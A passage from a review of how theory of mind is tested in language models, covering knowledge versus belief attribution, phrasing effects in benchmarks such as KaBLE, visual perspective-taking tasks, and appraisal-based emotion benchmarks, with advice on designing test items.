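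Nagel (2020), in *The distinctive character of knowledge*, agrees that knowledge comes first but thinks the list of features does not explain why, because belief shares some of them. Another person can have true beliefs that I lack, and beliefs aren't tied to one sense. The experiments are also ambiguous. Someone who knows that the ball is in the drawer reaches for the drawer, and so does someone who merely has a true belief that it is there, so correctly predicting the reach does not show which state the observer attributed to them. Some of the experimenters labelled their own control condition "true belief".

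Nagel proposes instead that knowledge is a single kind of state that can only match the facts, and that belief is a looser version of it. Suppose a cage contains a hidden zebra and a donkey painted to look like one. A visitor who sees only the donkey will say, correctly, that there is a zebra in the cage, but an observer who learns about the cage from that visitor is relying on luck. On this account, people attribute knowledge easily because doing so is part of learning about the world, while recognising a true belief requires working out what the person thinks and then checking it against the facts.

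The replies dispute what exactly comes first, but leave the order of development largely intact. That is enough to justify separate tests of knowledge attribution and belief attribution in people. It doesn't show that a language model acquires the two abilities in the same order, or that they are separate in a model.

### Knowledge as a formula

Computational models of theory of mind often use the older view as a shortcut:

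knows(Nadia, p) = believes(Nadia, p) and p

*Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025) treats knowledge as true belief in a study of how people describe the beliefs of a player who searches boxes for coloured keys. The player believes a statement if they give it a probability above a set threshold, and knows it if it is also true. For example, if the threshold were 0.8 and the player gave a probability of 0.9 to "the red key is in box 1", they would know this as long as the key was really there.

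The formula captures factivity, since its second half fails whenever p is false, but it leaves out how the person came by the belief. A player who has never opened box 1 but feels sure the key is there would count as knowing where it is if the guess happened to be right. Nadia, with her streak of mud, would count as knowing too. The formula also can't directly represent someone as knowing more than the observer. An observer who is unsure whether the key is in box 1 can't fill in the second half, and would need a further rule for "the player knows whether it is".

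A system can also represent what others know without representing what they believe. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes memo, a programming language for modelling how people reason about each other, and memo-junior, a reduced version that has "knows" but no "thinks". In one false-belief task, a sweet tube contains a pencil, and a friend hasn't looked inside. In memo, the programmer can give the friend a separate belief that the tube contains sweets, so the model predicts that the friend will say "sweets". In memo-junior, the closest option is to connect the friend directly to the observer's own record of the contents, so the model predicts "pencil", the same mistake three-year-olds typically make.

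### KaBLE and users who are wrong

The largest test of whether language models separate knowledge, belief and fact is KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation). In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) collected 500 true statements from ten subjects, including history, medicine and law, and altered each one slightly to make a false version. For example, they changed the country in "QR codes were invented in Japan in 1994" to the UK. They put each of the 1,000 statements into 13 question templates, which gave 13,000 questions. The model answers "yes", "no" or "undeterminable".

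| What the question asks for | Template | Accepted answer when p is false |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Is it true that p? | No, or undeterminable |
| The user's belief | I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | Yes |
| Another person's belief | James believes that p. Does James believe that p? | Yes |
| A fact the user claims to know | I know that p. Is it true that p? | No fixed answer |

The best-known result on the second template comes from a larger comparison of 24 models that Suzgun and colleagues published in 2025. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when the user's belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason before answering, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Both models are well behind today's leading ones.

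Across the 15 models in the 2024 version, accuracy on false beliefs averaged 80.7% when the question attributed the belief to James or Mary, but only 54.4% when the user stated it as their own. Suzgun and colleagues worry that a model used in medicine or counselling could fail to acknowledge what a patient believes.

They also conclude that models lack a firm grasp of factivity. The evidence for this is harder to interpret, because "yes" and "no" are both consistent with factivity when the statement in the fourth template is false. A model that accepts the user's claim to know it will answer "yes", since nobody can know something false, while one that checks the statement will answer "no", which implies that the user doesn't really know it.

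### The effect of phrasing

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (August 2026), Nguyen and Salim repeated the second template with 18 expressions in place of "believe". They tested ten models with publicly available weights, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. For each expression, they subtracted the models' accuracy on false statements from their accuracy on true ones.

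With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the statement was true than when it was false. This gap rose to 49 points for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", the models were 14 points less accurate when the statement was true.

This reversal is what one would expect if models tend to correct users. Someone who believes a false statement is mistaken, and so is someone who doubts a true one, and those are the cases in which the models most often failed to confirm what the user had just said. (The result for "remember" is harder to interpret. In its strict sense the verb is factive, so a model could reasonably say that nobody remembers QR codes being invented in the UK. "Am certain" isn't factive, and its gap was almost as large.)

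The models' written reasoning points to the same explanation. Nguyen and Salim used another language model to sort 9,000 responses by their main strategy, which in 42.9% of cases was to check whether the statement was true. When the statement was false, those responses were right only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. To test whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added one sentence to the prompt. The table gives average accuracy for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

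| Added instruction | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 48.3% |
| Check the facts first | 84.4% | 37.2% |
| You may or may not check the facts | 87.1% | 56.8% |
| Your job is not fact checking | 94.5% | 80.7% |

The last instruction also reminded the model that the question was about the user's stated belief. It made the biggest difference to the models that had done worst. With "believe", one Qwen 3.5 model went from 33% to 96% on false statements. Gemma 3 27B scored 97% without any help.

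Nguyen and Salim also intervened inside the models, reducing the weight each one gave to the user's statement while producing its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59% to 71% and barely affected how well the model judged whether the statements were true. The other nine models improved little or not at all, so the instruction is better evidence than this intervention that a habit of checking facts causes the errors.

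So KaBLE's belief questions are weak evidence about mind-reading. The question "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" contains its own answer, so a system with no concept of belief could get it right by matching the words. A wrong answer is also weak evidence that a model can't attribute beliefs, since adding a single sentence often fixes it. The model may be correcting the belief instead of reporting it. The gap between users and third parties supports this explanation, because the two templates differ only in who holds the belief, and a model trained to help its user would be more likely to correct the user than to correct James.

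The habit still matters in practice, because someone who asks an assistant to summarise what they have said wants their views reported accurately, including the mistaken ones. But Nguyen and Salim did not test DeepSeek R1 or any closed-weight model, such as GPT-4o. They also used only single questions, so their results don't show whether one instruction would work through a long conversation.

### How "thinks" gives the answer away

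The wording of a question can also help a model. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) used 192 short passages built like the Sally-Anne task, except that in half of them the first character watches the second one move the object. Some passages end with an unfinished sentence like "John thinks the book is in the" and others with one like "John looks for the book in the", and the test-taker supplies the place.

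Both phrases should lead to the same answer. But with "thinks", the 613 people and, on average, the 41 language models chose the original location more often, as if John had missed the move. The effect was about as large in people as in a typical model. However, people were much more sensitive than any model to whether John had seen the move.

The likely explanation lies in how people use the two verbs. If I know that Bo went to the shop and Alex knows it too, I would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the shop". Saying "Alex thinks" suggests that I am unsure, or that Alex is wrong. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, suggest that models pick up this association from text. They tested 17 models on the same passages. The results for one of them, OLMo 2 13B, at the end of its initial training show how much the verb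 can matter:

| End of the passage | Character missed the move | Character saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| "goes to get the book from the" | 54.2% correct | 89.6% correct |
| "thinks the book is in the" | 93.8% correct | 18.8% correct |

The model scores 94% on false-belief passages that use "thinks", but it is usually wrong about a character who watched the object move and so knows where it is. Apes and young children find the second situation easier than the first. A tester who used only the false-belief passages might conclude that the model understands beliefs very well.

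Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found a direction in the internal activity of a smaller OLMo 2 model that corresponds to the difference between the two endings. When they added this direction to the model's activity on passages without "thinks", the model did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, as it would if the word were there. This is good evidence that the verb itself affects the answers.

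The effect even extends to the character who moved the object. In one passage from *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026), David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. Marta knows where the wine is, but when passages like this ended with words such as "Marta thinks the wine is in the", OLMo 2 13B tended to favour the original place. It did better at identifying who had moved the object, so the error wasn't simply a failure to follow the story.

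These experiments compared "thinks" with action verbs, such as "looks for" and "goes to get", but none compared it directly with "knows". If the explanation is right, "knows" should push answers towards the object's real location.

### What a good knowledge item needs

The tester should make up the facts. KaBLE's statements are about the real world, so a model's own knowledge interferes with answering the question. If an invented story says that Nadia's car has a scratch, the model has no outside information to check that against.

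The right answer should also depend only on what the character has learned. In one version of the story, a neighbour might ring Nadia before six to say that Omar has scraped her car. In another, the neighbour might ring to say that he has parked in the side street. Nadia knows about the scratch only in the first version, but both contain a phone call, a neighbour and a remark about Omar. A model that associates phone calls with finding things out will get the second wrong. Other versions could let her see the scratch or work it out, to check that the model doesn't tie knowledge to one source.

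To separate ignorance from false belief, the tester should ask at least two questions about each story, one about whether Nadia knows of the scratch and one about what she thinks. The options for the second should include "she has no view". The tester should also vary the verb, and could follow Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who in part of their analysis gave credit only if a model was right both with "thinks" and without it.

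Some questions should concern things that the character knows and the model doesn't. For example, a tester could ask who could explain why the car is in the side street. The answer is Omar, but the story never gives the reason, so the model can't find the answer by relying on its own view of the facts. It must keep Omar's knowledge separate from its own, even though no one holds a false belief.

Cases like the streak of mud or the neighbour and the blue hatchback are the hardest to write, but only they can show whether a model distinguishes knowledge from true belief or tracks how a person thinks of something. The tester should first try them on a varied group of people and keep only those on which nearly everyone agrees.

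## What another person can see and hear

Working out what Nadia knows about the scratch often starts with what she could see or hear. A percept is what a person sees, hears or otherwise senses from where they are. If Nadia walks round the car, her percepts change at once, but she still knows what she saw on the other side.

Psychologists divide visual perspective-taking into two levels. Level 1 is working out whether someone can see a thing, such as whether Nadia can see the scratch on a car door. Level 2 is working out how things look from that person's position. If Omar sits at the wheel and Nadia stands in front of the car facing him, the wing mirror on his left is on her right.

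*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) summarises evidence that Level 1 and Level 2 perspective taking are different skills in people. Level 1 judgements are fast and need little more than a line of sight, while Level 2 judgements take effort because people have to set aside their own view and mentally rotate the scene. In brain imaging studies, Level 2 tasks activate the right temporo-parietal junction, a region that helps people distinguish themselves from others and attribute mental states, but Level 1 tasks do not. Similarly, people easily judge whether something is in front of another person but find it harder to judge whether it is on that person's left.

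### From seeing to believing

Suppose the scratch is on the door facing the road and Nadia is standing on the pavement. A reader can work out her belief in three steps:

1. **Perception:** She cannot see the door that faces the road.
2. **Knowledge:** Nobody has told her about the scratch, so she does not know about it.
3. **Belief:** She still thinks the car is as she left it.

A model that wrongly places Nadia in the road will conclude that she sees the scratch, knows about it and believes her car is damaged. Its reasoning from perception to belief is sound, but its final answer is wrong. A tester who asks only the belief question will mistake this error for a failure to understand belief.

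In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the links separately. They used two existing benchmarks: ToMi, whose stories resemble the Sally-Anne task, and FANToM, in which people join and leave a conversation. They recorded which characters perceived each sentence, then asked eight models of the time to do the same. On average, the models were right on 78.1% of the ToMi sentences and 92.6% of the FANToM sentences. Most models did about equally well whether or not the story involved a false belief.

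Next, Jung and colleagues gave the models the correct list along with the story and asked the belief questions. Most still did much worse on false beliefs than on true ones in the ToMi stories. The trouble seemed to lie in working out what a character believed from what the character had perceived.

A third version left out every sentence describing something the character had not perceived. The table gives accuracy on the ToMi stories for the five models tested this way.

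| Model | False belief, full story and list | False belief, shortened story | True belief, full story and list | True belief, shortened story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.3% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 99.3% | 85.4% | 66.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38.4% | 98.7% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32.0% | 98.0% | 81.0% | 67.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.7% | 97.0% | 89.4% | 75.7% |

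With the unseen events gone, every model got nearly all the false-belief questions right. Jung and colleagues conclude that the models had weak inhibitory control, meaning they struggled to ignore information irrelevant to the question. But the last place the shortened story mentions for the object is where the character thinks it is, so a model can answer correctly without considering anyone's beliefs.

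Four of the five true-belief scores fell, which is odd because the deletions should have removed little that mattered. The wording of the questions may be partly responsible. Jung and colleagues note that a rival method, which did better on true beliefs, also replaced questions such as "Where will Bob look for the celery?" with "Where is the celery?"

This doesn't show that language models are good at perspective-taking in general. ToMi assumes that everyone in a room perceives everything that happens there, and Jung and colleagues treated everyone in a FANToM conversation as hearing all of it. A model can therefore list the perceivers by tracking who has come in and who has left. *PICTURE* (2026), which reuses Jung and colleagues' method, even states in the prompt that characters perceive whatever happens in their location and nothing that happens elsewhere. Nothing in these stories blocks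 anyone's view or looks different from another angle.

Scoring each sentence separately also hides some important errors. A model that gets nine out of ten sentences right scores 90%, but it may still get the belief wrong if the sentence it misses is the one in which the object moves.

### CogToM's perception questions

CogToM, on which the median percept score was only about 20%, asks for something quite different. Its percept category contains two tasks.

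The **picture identification task** has 200 questions. In the published example, a die on a table has pictures in place of the numbers one to six: a sun, a moon, a star, a cloud, an umbrella and a snowflake, in that order. Opposite faces add up to seven. "You" see the sun, and the model has to say what Zhang Qiang, who is standing opposite, sees. The sun stands for one, so he sees six, the snowflake. In a second question, Wang Wei sees the moon, and the model has to say what Li Na sees from the other side of the table. The answer is the umbrella.

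The **spatial construction task** has 300 questions. In the example, four objects stand at the corners of a square table, with one person on each side. The scene describes the table from "your" side, and the questions ask what each of the other three people sees:

| Viewer | Near row, left to right | Far row, left to right |
|---|---|---|
| You | pencil, mouse | bottle, apple |
| Person on your left | bottle, pencil | apple, mouse |
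| Person on your right | mouse, apple | pencil, bottle |
| Person opposite | apple, bottle | mouse, pencil |

These four views are also the four options for every question in the example, so each wrong option is what somebody else at the table sees. A model that always chose its own view would score zero. This mistake could help explain the low median, but Tong and colleagues do not report which wrong options the models chose. It cannot explain errors on the die example, where the options do not include the picture the first viewer sees.

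The 20% median therefore rests on 500 questions, many of which are nearly the same. Tong and colleagues made the spatial questions, which are three-fifths of the percept questions, by using a script to swap different objects into five examples. A model that misreads one layout will probably misread dozens of copies of it.

It is also unclear how hard people find these questions. Tong and colleagues report 100% human agreement on the percept tasks, but their table gives 93.6% for picture identification and no figure for spatial construction, which skipped the stage where two people answered each question.

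Two tasks that CogToM puts in other categories also depend on perception. In the **see-know task**, Kazuha says that there is treasure under a maple tree. Ayaka and Shogun are watching, but Yoimiya is asleep. Shogun then leaves, Kokomi comes in, and Kazuha says that there is also treasure under a cherry tree. The model has to say who will dig under each tree. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on this task, compared with 96% on one about hidden emotions. The task is similar to what Jung and colleagues tested, except that a person can be in the room without seeing or hearing what happens.

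The other task, which CogToM classifies as knowledge, is the only one of the four that distinguishes what a person can see from what they can hear. Someone plays a rain stick, a tube of seeds that sounds like rain, in front of a blind person and a deaf person. According to the answer key, the blind person will think it is raining and the deaf person will think they are watching a martial-arts display. Models averaged about 50%. Reviewers found defects in 27.6% of the draft questions for this task, which is not surprising, since a blind person indoors might well recognise a rain stick.

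### Other minds or spatial reasoning

In both of CogToM's percept tasks, the correct answer would be the same if a camera replaced the person opposite and the question asked what its picture would show. A model could therefore get these questions right without attributing a mental state to anyone, and could get them wrong only because it cannot rotate a table or work out the opposite face of a die. CogToM also bans written reasoning, which is a severe restriction on a task with several spatial steps.

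Work with pictures suggests that rotation is only part of the difficulty. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. The models saw a card and had to say what a toy monkey facing them would see on it, which meant turning the image through 180 degrees. Of these models, 91.3% scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and about 76% of the errors repeated the camera's view. Most models could handle the component abilities but not combine them, and did worse than their scores on those abilities predicted. This might be a specific weakness in taking another's viewpoint or a general weakness in combining steps.

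Comparing these questions with ones that involve no minds would help separate difficulty with spatial reasoning from difficulty with reasoning about minds. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) generated stories by program and asked some questions about mental states and others about the state of the world. Most models did better on the questions about the world, which suggests that reasoning about minds adds some difficulty of its own. But some models also reasoned more accurately about a person than about an inanimate object, so replacing the person with a camera could make a question harder for reasons unrelated to space.

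Models may also separate the two kinds of reasoning less sharply than testers do. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked for the parts of Qwen2.5-14B that produce its answers to false-belief questions. One group of components detects when a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a later group retrieves the answer. They compared false beliefs with cases that involve no mind, such as an outdated photograph, and concluded that general mechanisms are partly responsible for the model's answers. They leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to belief.

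On balance, CogToM's percept score is better evidence about spatial reasoning in text than about understanding other people, so Chung and colleagues were sensible to leave the percept questions ungrouped. They still counted them in CogToM's total. The best model answered 75.2% of the 505 ungrouped CogToM questions correctly, but these may include other kinds of question, so we can't conclude from this score that newer models have overcome the problem.

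### A grid world

Written stories usually tell the reader who is in the room and who has left. Ma and colleagues argue that this reduces differences in what people perceive to simple rules about negation in the prompt, and they prefer to test models in simulated surroundings. Their small pilot used MiniGrid, a grid world of rooms and objects. It had nine tasks covering the mental states on the ATOMS list, plus a "reality check" on whether the model could follow what happened, with 100 questions for each.

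The belief task repeats the Sally-Anne story on the grid, with one agent moving a ball while another is behind a closed door. Two other tasks also depend on perception. One is to identify which object's location an agent doesn't know, and the other is to predict how an agent will react to a good or bad deed that it may not have witnessed.

In the percept task, the model reads everything an agent did and has to infer whether the agent could see the whole grid or only part of it. For example, an agent that heads straight for an object several rooms away can probably see it, while one that looks into each room in turn probably cannot. None of CogToM's percept questions require a model to infer what someone sees from what they do.

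GPT-4 got 83% on the reality check, a question about which object was closest at the end, and 95% when the prompt included a worked example. It also got 91% on predicting an agent's next subgoal. But Ma and colleagues found both models they tested, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, weak on the limits of agents' perception, missing knowledge, preferences, and beliefs about beliefs.

The pilot tested 2023 models, and Ma and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept. The models read a description of the world, a statement of what the agents could observe and a list of actions, then picked a letter, without moving around the grid or looking at it. The pilot therefore still tests spatial reasoning in text. Its reality check at least shows whether a model has lost track of the scene before anyone draws conclusions about its grasp of beliefs.

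### An attribute or a diagnostic step

There is a good case for testing percepts separately from beliefs. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a repair over a video call needs directions from their own point of view, such as "the screw on your left". An assistant that describes its own view will send them to the wrong screw, even if it understands their beliefs perfectly. A question about someone's beliefs can also fail to reveal what they saw. For example, Nadia might see a scratch and take it for dirt.

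But for most tests of theory of mind, questions about what a person can see or hear are more useful for finding where a model's reasoning goes wrong. If a model says that Nadia can see the scratch and that she thinks the car is damaged, it has probably misjudged what she can see. If it says that she can't see the scratch and hasn't been told about it, but that she thinks the car is damaged, the error is in how it infers her belief from what she has seen and heard. The tester should ask these questions in separate conversations, because Chung and colleagues found that including a related question can change a model's answer.

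Testers should therefore treat the two levels differently. Level 1 questions are short, so a tester can add one to any question about knowledge, belief or emotion that depends on what a character witnessed. Level 2 questions should be scored separately and compared with matched questions in which a camera replaces the person. If a model does equally badly on both sets, the tester should attribute the failure to spatial reasoning rather than theory of mind.

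## Emotion

What Nadia sees affects what she believes, which affects how she feels. Psychologists often divide theory of mind into a cognitive part, working out what people think, know or intend, and an affective part, working out what they feel. They disagree about which part children master first. Affective theory of mind differs from empathy in the sense of sharing a feeling, since Nadia could work out that Omar feels guilty without feeling guilty herself.

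### Three tasks that share a name

"Emotion understanding" can refer to three tasks that call for different skills.

The simplest emotion task is recognising an expression, such as naming the emotion on Omar's face as he hands back the keys. The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test is of this kind. In *Theory of Mind Is Not Theory of Emotion*, Oakley, Brewer and colleagues (2016) gave it to 19 autistic and 23 non-autistic people, with the groups matched on alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions. The groups did not differ significantly on the eyes test, but the autistic group did worse on a test about what characters in a film were thinking and feeling. When the researchers instead divided the participants by alexithymia, the group with more of it did worse on the eyes test but not on the film test. The samples were small, but this pattern is hard to explain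 if both tests measure the same ability.

A second task is knowing how people typically feel in a situation. In an item from *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), 18-year-old Lucy comes home to study while her brother has classmates round. He accidentally plays an old home video on a large screen, and it shows Lucy at ten performing a "princess show" in a bedsheet. Without knowing anything else about her, most readers would predict that she is embarrassed.

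The third is inferring how a particular person feels, given what that person believes and wants. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Amy, who has applied to a local state college and a private liberal arts college. The state college rejects her and the private one accepts her. She is disappointed if she wanted to go to the state college and happy if she wanted the private one, so knowing how applicants usually feel about a rejection isn't enough to tell how she feels.

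Under the two criteria from *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, recognising an expression doesn't test theory of mind, and questions about typical feelings, such as whether Omar feels guilty, test it only weakly. Inferring how a particular character feels can meet both criteria, but only if the character's beliefs or desires differ from the test-taker's and the difference changes the answer.

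Even Amy's case has a shortcut, because a model could match "wants the local state college" with "rejected from the local state college" and conclude that she feels bad. A better item requires the model to infer the belief or desire, as the question about how Nadia feels at six does.

### Appraisal theory

Appraisal theory holds that emotions come from a person's appraisal of an event, meaning how they evaluate it against their goals and expectations, rather than directly from the event. This explains why the same event can produce different emotions in different people. Common appraisals include whether the person wanted the outcome, whether they expected it, who caused it, whether they had any control over it, and whether it was fair. Gandhi and colleagues cite a review that found 47 dimensions of appraisal.

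Combinations of appraisals distinguish emotions more finely than a division into good and bad does. In the scheme Gandhi and colleagues used, people who get what they want feel joyful if they had control over the outcome and grateful if they did not. People who don't get what they want feel frustrated if they had control and disappointed if they did not.

Observers can use the same reasoning to predict someone else's emotion. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) presents a computer model of this reasoning, based on "Split or Steal", a game from the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two players, say Arthur and Bella, secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

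The model predicts Arthur's emotions in three steps.

**Inferring what he wants and believes.** The model assumes that players care to varying degrees about winning money, about not getting more than the other player and about not getting less. They also care what the audience will conclude about their motives. For each possible set of concerns and beliefs about Bella, the model calculates how attractive splitting and stealing would be, and how likely Arthur would be to choose each one. It then uses Bayes's rule to reason backwards from his choice:

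P(wants and beliefs | choice) ∝ P(choice | wants and beliefs) × P(wants and beliefs)

As an invented example, suppose half of all players dislike taking advantage of others, and 80% of those players split, compared with 30% of the rest. If Arthur splits, the probability that he dislikes taking advantage of others rises from 50% to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.15), or about 73%.

Once both choices are public, the model calculates how good the outcome is by Arthur's standards and how much it differs from what he expected. It also calculates how much better or worse things would have been if he had chosen differently, and if Bella had. Applying these calculations to his concerns produces 19 appraisals.

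Houlihan and colleagues asked 554 people to predict how strongly players would feel 20 emotions after various games. The model learned from their answers how each emotion depends on the appraisals. For instance, a player's envy increases when he ends up further behind the other player than he expected, and when he would have been less far behind if the other player had chosen differently.

Houlihan and colleagues then tested the model on predictions that 1,512 other people made about 20 players, each shown in a photograph with a short description, such as "Software engineer at Google". They compared the full model with two cut-down versions. The table shows how closely each version matched these predictions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

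| Version of the model | Strength of each emotion | How predictions for a particular player differ from those for a player in general |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| Does not infer wants and beliefs from the player's choice | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Considers only money | 0.663 | 0.116 |

The cut-down versions do fairly well in the first column, but the second shows that they can hardly predict how one player's feelings will differ from another's in the same situation. For example, when Bella steals after Arthur splits, people expect Arthur to feel more envy if he is the software engineer than if he is a city councillor, because they think the engineer cares more about being taken advantage of. Similarly, a language model that knew only how people typically feel might get a good average score on an emotion test and still be unable to infer how an individual feels.

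Houlihan and colleagues modelled how people predict emotions but did not test whether those predictions are accurate. The predicted differences between players come partly from stereotypes about jobs and faces, so agreeing with people on them isn't always desirable. The model also leaves out hope and fear, which concern things that have not happened yet.

### Nadia before and after

The same kind of calculation works for the car, using invented numbers. Suppose Nadia values getting the car back on time at 2 points and getting it back undamaged at 6. When she lends it, she thinks Omar has a 75% chance of being on time and takes it for granted that he won't damage it, so she expects 0.75 × 2 + 6 = 7.5 points.

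| | At six, before she sees the scratch | After she sees it |
|---|---|---|
| What she thinks she has got back | Car on time and undamaged | Car on time but scratched |
| Value to her | 8 | 2 |
| Difference from what she expected | +0.5 | −5.5 |
| Value if Omar had driven more carefully | She has no reason to wonder | 8 |
| Likely emotion | Mildly pleased | Annoyed with Omar |

The car is scratched in both columns. At six it is worth only 2 points to her, but she feels as if it were worth 8, because her appraisal depends on what she believes. A model that uses the facts instead of her beliefs will predict annoyance before she feels it.

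The second column depends on who Nadia thinks is responsible. If she thinks a passing cyclist scraped the car, the loss is the same, but she has no reason to be annoyed with Omar. If she then learns that Omar did it and parked out of sight, she also has to appraise his failure to tell her, which might hurt her more than the damage. If she was about to scrap the car, she might not care about the scratch at all and mind only that he didn't tell her.

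### Whether emotion is redundant

If beliefs and desires determine appraisals, and appraisals determine emotions, testing emotion separately may seem unnecessary. In the invented example of 100 borrowers, knowing who felt guilty didn't improve the forecasts.

Even if a person's beliefs and desires determine their emotion, someone who knows those beliefs and desires can still infer the wrong emotion, just as a pupil who can read the numbers 17 and 23 may still multiply them incorrectly. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that language models make this kind of error. The researchers collected 1,000 accounts of real emotional events and asked the writers how they had appraised each event and what they had felt. They then had six language models predict the appraisals and emotions from the accounts.

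PsyLLM, a model trained on counselling dialogues, predicted the writers' appraisals best but came fifth out of six at naming their emotions. When Sun and colleagues gave the models the writer's own explanation as well as the story, all six predicted appraisals better. But the emotions they chose for each story matched the writer's hardly any better on average, although some other measures of emotion naming improved. Predicting appraisals and naming emotions therefore seem to be partly separate skills in these models.

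Mixed feelings are a problem for tests that ask about only one desire. Of the 1,000 accounts, 456 included a positive emotion and 771 a negative one, so at least 227 included both. Nadia may be glad to have her car back and annoyed about the door. Each feeling corresponds to a different desire, so this is consistent with the idea that beliefs and desires determine emotions. But a model could correctly answer that she wanted the car back by six and still fail to identify which feeling is stronger.

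Because people can hide their emotions, a tester should ask separately what a character feels and what he lets others see. Omar may feel guilty but smile as he hands over the keys because he doesn't want Nadia to suspect anything. His beliefs and desires can explain both the guilt and the smile, so hidden emotion doesn't show that emotion questions are necessary.

The objection is weakest when an emotion changes a belief. Once Nadia is angry, she might decide, without any new evidence, that Omar is careless about everything or that he chose the side street to deceive her. An observer who knew only her earlier beliefs and desires would not expect the change. Houlihan and colleagues' model could not represent it, because in that model beliefs affect emotions but not the reverse.

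People also often see an emotion first and use it to infer the beliefs and desires behind it. A friend who sees that Amy is disappointed, and knows which college rejected her, can infer that she wanted to go there even if nobody has said so. Emotion would be redundant only for an observer who already knew all of Amy's beliefs and desires, including how strong they were, and made no mistakes in reasoning from them.

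Emotions matter in practice too. Gandhi and colleagues cite Anthropic figures suggesting that about 3% of conversations with its assistant Claude are about emotional matters, such as relationships or loneliness. Claude has so many users that this is a large number of conversations.

### A benchmark built on appraisals

*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) presents a test for language models based on appraisal theory. Its stories have the same structure as "Split or Steal" and come in three settings: the game show, a business deal and a couple deciding whether to commit to each other. In each story, two people promise to cooperate and then make their choices in secret.

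Each story has one of four outcomes. The main character thinks the outcome is fair, thinks it is unfair, or has no stated opinion. He holds himself, the other person or both responsible, or again has no stated opinion. This gives 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 versions, and three settings with three phrasings of each bring the total to 432. The model chooses which of six emotions the character most likely feels: anger, disappointment, joy, pride, regret or relief.

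The four models scored similarly. Gemma 7B got 57.9%, o3-mini 55.6%, Mistral 7B 54.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 52.0%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. All four are small or old by current standards.

The models also rated how strongly the character felt each emotion. Some of them, especially Gemma, gave high anger ratings whenever the character thought the outcome was unfair, regardless of what it was. Information about who was responsible made little difference, although appraisal theory predicts more anger when the character blames the other person. Yeo and Jaidka conclude that the models rely on quick associations, such as unfairness with anger, instead of weighing the whole situation. The small effect of responsibility supports this conclusion. The effect of unfairness is weaker evidence for it, since someone who thinks he has been treated unfairly may well be angry even if the outcome looks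 good from outside.

In another 150 items, the models had to infer from the character's emotion what had happened and how he appraised it. They mostly linked anger, disappointment and regret to the outcome in which he cooperated and the other person did not. They rarely chose the outcome in which neither cooperated, though he would have received just as little.

The main problem with this benchmark is its answer key. Yeo and Jaidka took the correct emotions from appraisal theory and did not ask people to answer the questions. They predict anger, disappointment and regret for a character who cooperates while the other person doesn't, and joy, relief and regret when both cooperate. The stated appraisals may sometimes favour one of these emotions, but a model that answers "disappointed" where the key has "angry" hasn't clearly made a mistake.

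Gandhi and colleagues generated 1,280 questions from 20 background stories like Amy's and collected about 20 human answers to each. In the stories about whether an outcome was safe and expected, participants chose the same emotion as most other participants 69% of the time, but they chose the emotion predicted by theory only 41% of the time. If a tester had used the theory as the answer key, people would have seemed bad at understanding emotions.

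Gandhi and colleagues therefore treated the majority answer as correct, and three models from 2023 and 2024 did well by that standard. In the stories about goals and control, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the majority's emotion 62% of the time, compared with 64% for the average participant. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their agreement with people by 6.9 percentage points across all tasks.

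### AffToM

*AffToM* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that models have much more trouble with emotion when several people are involved. The benchmark uses 258 videos, mostly short dramas and film or television clips in Chinese and English, averaging 6.1 minutes. AI agents listed the events and characters in each video and wrote questions about them, and human reviewers checked the questions. The test has 1,922 questions, 1,822 multiple-choice and 100 open-ended.

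The multiple-choice questions fall into two groups. **Individual questions** are about one character. This group is officially called "individual affective reasoning", but it also covers preferences, hidden intentions and personality, so its average score doesn't measure emotion reasoning alone. **Multi-party questions** are about what one character thinks another believes or feels, sometimes with a third person in the chain.

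In the main example, a husband watches his wife come across two medical reports:

1. She sees a forged report that says he is infertile.
2. He concludes that she now wrongly believes this, and that she feels wronged.
3. Later, he sees her discover the genuine report.
4. He concludes that she now knows the truth, and that she feels disbelief and guilt.

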